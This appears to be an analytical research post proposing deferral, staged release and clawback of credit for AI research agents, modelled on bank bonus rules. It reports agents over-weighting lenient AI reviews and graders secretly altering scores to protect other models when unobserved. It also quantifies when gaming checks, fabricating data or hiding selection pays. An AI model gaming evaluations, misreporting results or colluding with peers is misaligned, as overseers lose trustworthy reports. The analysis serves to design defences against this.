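Many research claims can't be reduced to a theorem or a number. Kirgis and colleagues tested two agents on this kind of work, using the research questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about how to detect changes in data that could make a model unreliable. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

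The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the resulting papers in depth, as if for a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

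The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, had already spent months on their own answers, and were coauthors of the evaluation. These are weaknesses, but the judges' objections were specific. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect changes in the data. When they failed, it concluded that no such method would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

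Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their results. If the payer had required only a successful rerun, both agents could have received full credit within days for papers whose conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

AI reviewers are faster than human experts, but one of the tools the agents used recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable reviews too much weight. An agent that could choose its own reviewer would have a reason to choose the most lenient one.

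Ordinary peer review is also unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A single acceptance should therefore release only part of the credit. The original authors' reviews were more thorough, but they took days of expert time, which would be expensive for thousands of claims.

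The periods in the table are rough judgements based on this evidence. Nobody has tested them.

| Type of claim | Check | Suggested hold period |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a Lean proof | Computer check, and an expert comparison of the formal statement with the claim | Days |
| Numbers computed from existing data | Independent rerun | Days to weeks |
| Originality | Literature search, and time for specialists to object | Weeks to months |
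| Answer to an open-ended question | In-depth review by more than one expert | Months |
| Proof without formalisation | Expert reading, or later formalisation | Months to two years |
| Finding that needs new data | Replication | Until the replication is complete, with a backstop of three to five years |

### How much of the credit to hold

A long hold period does little if the agent gets most of its credit at the start. The following calculation is a new illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose an agent can always game the first evaluation, and

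- d is the share of the credit held back,
- F is the chance that someone discovers the trick during the hold period, and
- q is the chance that the payer can recover credit already paid after discovering the trick.

On average the agent keeps

(1 − d)(1 − qF) + d(1 − F)

of the credit for a gamed claim. The first term is the part paid at once, which the agent loses only if someone discovers the trick and the payer gets the credit back. The second is the part held back, which the agent loses whenever someone discovers the trick.

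An honest agent often has no result to report, so the fair comparison is with its chance of getting one that earns credit. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published 372 groups of results (about 9%). In a separate project, mathematicians tried the AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems and improved on the best known solution for 23 (34%) (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). These rates are rough guides because OpenAI chose which results to publish and some may be wrong. The table assumes that F is 0.7, both agents spend the same time on each attempt, and the payer never cancels honest credit by mistake.

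| Terms | Share of credit a gamed claim keeps | Compared with a 9% honest success rate | Compared with a 34% honest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% held, paid credit can't be recovered | 58% | 6.2 times as much | 1.7 times as much |
| 60% held, paid credit recovered half the time | 44% | 4.7 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| Everything held | 30% | 3.2 times as much | 0.9 times as much |

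Honest work earns more credit in only one of the six cases. Holding 60%, the share that banks must defer from the largest bonuses, is not enough even at the higher success rate. If the issuer can't recover credit it has already released, it would have to hold at least 94%. With 60% held, even if discovery were certain, the agent would keep 40% of the credit, more than the 34% it could expect from honest work.

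Agents have the most to gain from gaming when honest work is least likely to succeed. If honest work succeeds 9% of the time and all credit is held, gaming stops being worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 91%. Open-ended research may be even harder, since neither of the two main agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues produced an acceptable paper.

A penalty beyond the lost credit could close the gap. If all the credit is held and the chance of discovery is 70%, an agent caught gaming would also have to lose about 30% of the claim's value for gaming to be worth no more than a 9% chance of honest success. But a penalty also makes honest agents less willing to report results that might fail a check through bad luck.

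### Releasing credit in stages

Banks release deferred bonuses in yearly instalments, which leaves less to withhold if a problem appears late. In the rheumatology figures, about 33% of retractions come in the first year, 56% by the end of the second and 69% by the end of the third, though the first two figures are interpolations. If a payer released research credit in three equal yearly parts, an agent whose paper is eventually retracted would lose an average of 53% of it. If the payer held the whole amount for three years, the average loss would be 69%.

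It makes more sense to tie each stage of the release to a check on one part of the claim. For a formalised proof, the payer could release the credit for the theorem after a few days, the credit for originality after some months, and the rest once experts have confirmed that the written explanation is correct.

The early payments should still be small when the first check is easy to pass. Suppose 90% of gamed empirical findings survive a rerun of their code, but only 30% survive both the rerun and a replication. If the payer releases 20% of the credit after the rerun and 80% after the replication, an agent that games its findings keeps 42% of the credit on average, more than an honest agent with a 34% success rate. Releasing only 5% after the rerun lowers the gaming agent's average to 33%, just below what the honest agent earns.

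### What waiting costs

Long deferral is expensive in banking because bankers are impatient to be paid, but impatience hardly matters for a training reward. The main drawback of waiting is that stored attempts become less useful as models change. If an attempt's training value halves every six months, only 1.6% of it remains after three years. At that rate, if evidence about the claim built up steadily, the 1/Δr rule for bankers' bonuses would apply with this loss of value in place of impatience, and the best wait would be about nine months. If there is a single scheduled check, the developer should apply the reward as soon as the result is in.

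A replication that takes three years is almost useless for rewarding the model that made the claim, but it can still improve the scorer. If findings of a certain kind usually fail to replicate, the developer can give them less reward when training the next model. Long holds work better for money and reputation, especially when a company receives the credit.

A company, like a banker, values money less when it arrives later, though the effect may be small. The payer earns a return on the money during the hold, so the added cost depends only on the difference between the two sides' discount rates. If the payer discounts the future at 5% a year and a well-funded AI company at 10%, a three-year hold raises the cost of giving the company the same value by about 16%. For a banker whose discount rate is 25 percentage points above the payer's, the figure used earlier, the increase would be 112%.

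A small laboratory may be more like the banker. If it needs the credit from one project to pay for computing on the next, a three-year hold could put it out of business even if all its claims are correct. The payer could avoid this by covering research costs upfront, whatever the result, and holding back only the reward for success. The laboratory would still have to show that it had spent the money on real experiments.

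## When research credit should be reversed

A research claim can fail because the agent made up the data or because it did careful work and was unlucky. Clawback rules differ on whether fault should matter. British clawback depends on the employee's conduct or responsibility, while the American rule on corrected accounts is "no fault", according to National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks*. In a passage quoted in Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022), the SEC accepted that executives who played no direct part in an error could lose pay, because the law's purpose was to recover money paid by mistake.

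Both approaches have a use in research. If a result doesn't hold up, the payer can cancel the credit for it without blaming anyone. If the agent fabricated data or hid most of its results, losing that credit may be too mild a penalty, because an agent that risks only what it gained by cheating has little reason to stop.

The table lists proposed terms for both cases, drawn mainly from the PRA Rulebook, its accompanying guidance, and the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a staff guide to the American rule. Nobody has tested these terms on research agents.

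| Term | The result did not hold | The agent fabricated or hid results | Bank rule it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two independent replications fail | Invented data or unreported tests, even if the claim is true | American: corrected accounts. British: misbehaviour or material error |
| Standard of proof | Pass mark agreed before the replication | Reasonable evidence to cancel credit, more likely than not for a penalty | British: reasonable evidence |
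| Amount | Credit for the part that failed | All credit for the claim, plus a penalty | American: only the excess. British: no formula |
| Time limit | Release of the credit (no limit for scores) | Seven years after release, longer if an inquiry has begun | British: seven years from the award, or ten |
| Decision-maker | Automatic | A panel with no stake in the result | British: directors with no executive role |
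| Appeal | A further replication | Written reasons and a chance to reply | British: the same |
| Freeze | Credit for that claim | All the agent's unreleased credit | British: all awards to the person under investigation |

### What a failed replication proves

A replication can fail even though the claim is true, for instance because the new sample is too small. Suppose, in an invented example, that agents make 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. Replication fails for 20% of the true claims (140) and 90% of the false ones (270). If one failure is enough to cancel the credit, 34% of the 410 cancellations are for true claims.

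The payer could instead order a second replication whenever the first fails, and cancel the credit only if both fail. It could also use a third replication to decide cases where the first two have different results.

| Credit cancelled after | Replications needed | Sound claims cancelled | False claims let through | Share of cancellations that hit sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 1,000 | 140 | 30 | 34% |
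| Two failures out of two | 1,410 | 28 | 57 | 10% |
| Two failures out of three | 1,549 | 50 | 33 | 16% |

The second replication saves 112 sound claims and lets through 27 more false ones, which is probably worthwhile unless replications are very expensive. The case for a third is weaker because it catches 24 more false claims than the two-failure rule but also cancels 22 more sound ones.

Requiring two failed replications makes gaming more attractive. If gamed claims fail as often as other false ones, they keep their credit 19% of the time instead of 10%. An honest agent that reports only sound findings keeps credit for 96% of them, up from 80%. Gaming therefore earns more credit than honest work for any agent whose honest attempts succeed less than about 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% under the one-failure rule. At the 9% success rate suggested by OpenAI's mathematics release, gaming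 earns more under either rule. This is the main argument for an extra penalty for fabrication, but imposing one requires evidence that a replication can't provide.

### How to prove fabrication

Suppose the agents fabricated 30 of the 300 false claims and reached the other 270 honestly. Only about 24 of the 271 claims that fail twice, or 9%, would be fabricated, so a payer that treated every double failure as fraud would be wrong about 91% of the time.

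Better evidence can come from the agent's own records. A complete log shows how many experiments the agent ran, and the payer can compare this with the number in the report. If an agent ran 87 experiments and presents one as the only one, the log is enough to establish hidden selection. The payer doesn't have to work out what the agent intended, which is often the hardest thing to establish about a banker. But the log is useful only if the agent can't edit it, so the payer should ask for a protected log before the work starts and give no credit without one.

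An agent that fabricates evidence should lose its credit even if its claim turns out to be true. Otherwise, one that invented data for a real effect would pass an honest replication 80% of the time and receive credit for evidence it never collected. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance, misbehaviour or a failure of risk management can similarly justify cutting a banker's pay even if the bank loses no money.

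The British standard of "reasonable evidence" seems sensible for withholding credit on one claim, because the claimant can still produce the missing records. A penalty could put a small laboratory out of business, so the payer should first have to show that fabrication is more likely than not.

### What an honest error should cost

The American rule takes back only the excess pay. Suppose an agent receives one unit of credit for each percentage point by which its new method reduces errors. The agent claims 10 points, but two replications find 6. Under the American rule, the agent loses 4 units and keeps 6.

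Corrected accounts give a definite figure, but a replication gives only an estimate. If the true reduction is exactly 10 points and replication estimates have a standard deviation of 2, half will be below 10. A rule that deducts credit for every shortfall but never adds any for a higher estimate would take an average of 8% of the credit from an agent that correctly reported 10. The rule should adjust credit in both directions or ignore shortfalls within the margin of error.

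It is harder to decide whether an honest agent should lose more than the credit for the failed claim. Limiting the loss to that credit lets the agent work on ideas that will probably fail, but it also lets the agent report every idea it has, however unlikely, and leave others to pay for the replications. A further penalty would discourage both the risky work and the indiscriminate reporting.

The cost of caution appears in a model by Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*. An expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. If the client tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked and revises their opinion of the expert. The safe option reveals nothing, so the expert's reputation stays the same. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

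p = L / (G + b + L),

where L is what the expert loses in reputation after a failure, G is what the expert gains after a success, and b is a bonus for success. If a failure costs three times as much as a success gains and there is no bonus, the expert needs a 75% chance of success. A bonus worth twice G lowers this to 50%.

If an agent can lose only the credit for the claim, L is zero, and any chance of success makes the claim worth making. If L is a quarter of the credit for a successful claim, the chance of success must exceed 20%. The agent would then not report an idea with a 15% chance of being right, even if it could be far more valuable than an ordinary finding, unless whoever awards the credit gave more for important results.

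Lukyanov and Vlasova also show that the experts with the best reputations can become the most cautious if the harm from a failure grows with reputation and the gain from a success doesn't grow enough to compensate. A laboratory that gives most of its computing to the highest-scoring agents might therefore be favoring the agents with the least reason to try anything new. The model covers only one decision, though. Over many projects, a laboratory would probably notice an agent that never made a risky claim and think less of it.

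Asking the agent for the probability p that its claim will replicate can reduce the conflict. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to reward forecasts, the agent gains 2p − p² if the claim replicates and loses p² if it doesn't. The agent does best on average by giving its true estimate. If it says 15%, it gains about 0.28 or loses about 0.02. If it says 90%, it gains 0.99 or loses 0.81.

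An agent can then report a long shot at little risk, as long as it admits that the odds are low. But an agent that fabricates a claim with a 10% chance of replicating, and puts the chance at 90%, loses an average of 0.63. The rule still favours safe claims to some extent, because a claim with a 90% chance of replicating earns more on average than one with a 15% chance. To offset this, whoever awards the credit would have to scale it to the importance of the question.

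### Time limits

The PRA originally proposed a downturn as a ground for both malus and clawback, but dropped it as a ground for clawback before the final rules, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014). A similar split would suit research paid for in money. The payer could cancel escrowed credit if a result didn't hold up, but reclaim released credit only if someone was at fault. Otherwise a laboratory could never be sure it was safe to spend what it had earned.

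Scores are different because other people use them to decide which agents to trust. A score that still counts a refuted claim misleads those people, so the laboratory should correct it however late the refutation comes.

For fabrication, seven years is only a starting point, because nobody knows how long fabrication by research agents tends to stay hidden. The period should start when the payer releases the credit, so that every instalment can be reversed for the same length of time. The PRA's original proposal for bankers worked this way, with a period of six years from vesting.

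### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

If both sides agree on the pass mark in advance, a program can cancel the credit when two replications fail. Deciding whether a result was fabricated takes judgement, and the panel that decides should exclude the claimant, the replicators and the payer. Cancelled credit should go into a fund for future replications, so that neither the payer nor the replicator gains by finding fault.

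The most detailed British procedure for disputes protects bankers who have changed jobs. Before the old employer tells the new one to cut a replacement award, it must give the banker its reasons, let the banker argue against the cut, and consider those arguments. A banker who loses money because the employer acted unfairly can sue.

A research claimant would also need the replicator's code and data, because a likely defence is that the replicator did something different. The copy of the model that made the claim may no longer be running, so the company behind it would have to bring the appeal. If the dispute is about whether a result holds, the company could pay for another replication and be refunded if the result replicates.

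If an agent makes many claims, freezing all its credit after one failed replication, like the British freeze, would be excessive. At the 20% failure rate for sound claims used above, an agent with 20 sound claims has a 99% chance of at least one failed replication, so its credit would be frozen most of the time. One failure should freeze only the credit for that claim and for results that depend on it. Evidence of fabrication is a good reason to freeze the rest, because the agent may have fabricated other results. The freeze also needs a deadline, or rivals could raise weak objections to keep an agent short of computing power.

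### Who else should lose credit

Many research systems have an orchestrating agent that divides a project among other agents and combines their results. Suppose it gives 50 agents one idea each to test, and none of the ideas works. There is a 92% chance that at least one agent will get a significant result at the 5% level. If the orchestrator reports only that result, the orchestrator is at fault, since all 50 agents have been honest. Penalising the agent that ran the lucky test would leave the orchestrator free to do the same again.

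When a result doesn't hold, everyone who received credit for it should lose their share, but a penalty for fault should depend on what each party did. When a British bank considers clawback after a failure of risk management, it must take into account how close the employee was to the failure and how much responsibility they had. For the orchestrator, the log would record whether it had seen the other 49 results.

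The team that set the task can also be at fault. If it rewarded only significant results and kept no record of failed tests, it made hidden selection likely, even if nobody intended it. The company should then lose part of its own fee.

If shared penalties apply to every mistake, supervisors have a reason to hide mistakes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance suggests a way to avoid this, because it targets people who knew about a problem and did too little. An orchestrator or team that promptly reports someone else's fabrication should therefore lose the credit for the claim but face no penalty.

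Separate training penalties for an orchestrator and its agents make little sense if they all run on the same weights, because an update to one changes all of them. The developer should instead penalize the step where the selection happened. Separate scores for each role could still be useful, since a model may be good at running experiments but bad at judging which results to report.

### Whether a model can check its own copies

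British banks must keep control staff independent of the units they oversee and must not tie the staff's pay to those units' results. An agent that tries to replicate a claim should likewise get the same fee whether or not the claim replicates. But a copy of the agent that made the claim could favour the claim even with no money at stake.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that language models judge an action safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found some self-preference in all of them. It also found signs of favouritism within one model family, with a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

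Some apparent favouritism may be deserved. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that is much better than its rival may prefer its own answers every time and be right. Early studies didn't separate this from bias. The result in *Self-Attribution Bias* is harder to explain this way, because the models judged identical actions differently depending on who had supposedly taken them.

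A model may also protect another model on purpose. In experiments led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, some models assigned to grade other models pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Their instructions didn't mention protecting the other model. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists score inflation among the ways models protect each other from shutdown, but it is a framework for organising such findings, so it doesn't count as a second test. A failed replication threatens a model with much less than shutdown, so a model replicating its work may have a weaker motive to cheat.

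Hiding the claimant's identity would probably help. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured whichever identity the researchers had assigned to them, even when it was false. But *Self-Attribution Bias* suggests models also recognise their own answers in some way, so removing the name may not be enough. The payer could give the replicator someone else's description of the experiment instead of the original paper.

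#### Shared mistakes

A copy of the claimant may repeat its mistakes even if it judges fairly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, but also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Choosing a strong model from another developer should therefore help, though perhaps less than hoped.

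In the 1,000-claim illustration, suppose a copy of the claimant carries out the first replication and repeats the mistake behind half of the 300 false claims, so those 150 always pass. In total, 165 false claims now pass instead of 30. If the copy still fails 140 sound claims, just over half of the claims that fail are sound, so a failed replication is now a weak reason to cancel credit.

The two replicators can also be too similar. If the second repeats the first's result half the time regardless of the evidence, about 25% of the claims that fail twice are sound, instead of 10%.

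Most of this evidence concerns how models answer questions or judge text. Collecting new data leaves less room for bias and shared mistakes, but the replicator still makes choices, such as which measurements to exclude. The payer should settle these choices before the replication starts and use replicators from at least two developers other than the claimant's. People should also recheck a random sample of the claims that pass, since a mistake common to all the models would not show up as a disagreement.

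### Credit for coming first

All these terms can fail if a laboratory rewards agents by rank. In the Bank of England experiments, malus reduced risk-taking less when people's bonuses depended on beating their peers. Research agents could face the same incentive if the best performer gets the most computing power.

Suppose ten agents compete for 100 hours of computing, and the agent with the highest score after checking gets all of them. An honest claim scores 5. A gamed claim scores 10, but a check has a 70% chance of exposing it and reducing its score to 0. If the laboratory instead gave one hour per point, an honest claim would earn 5 hours and a gamed claim an average of 3, so the check would be enough to deter gaming.

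In the contest, ten honest agents share first place and get 10 hours each. If one of them games its claim, it wins outright 30% of the time and averages 30 hours. If the other nine all game their claims, an honest agent wins only when the checks expose all nine. That happens about 4% of the time, so the honest agent averages about 4 hours, compared with nearly 10 if it gamed its claim too.

Taking more points from an exposed agent changes nothing, because it has already lost the contest. If it were also banned from the next three contests, it would lose 30 hours. Because exposure isn't certain, the average loss would be 21 hours, slightly more than the 20 it stood to gain by gaming while the others were honest. The ban works only if the owner can't enter the same model under another name.

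Ranking agents also makes them unsuitable to replicate each other's claims, since each moves up when another's claim fails. It would be safer to give computing resources to every agent that meets a fixed standard for replicated claims, so that no agent gains from another's failure.
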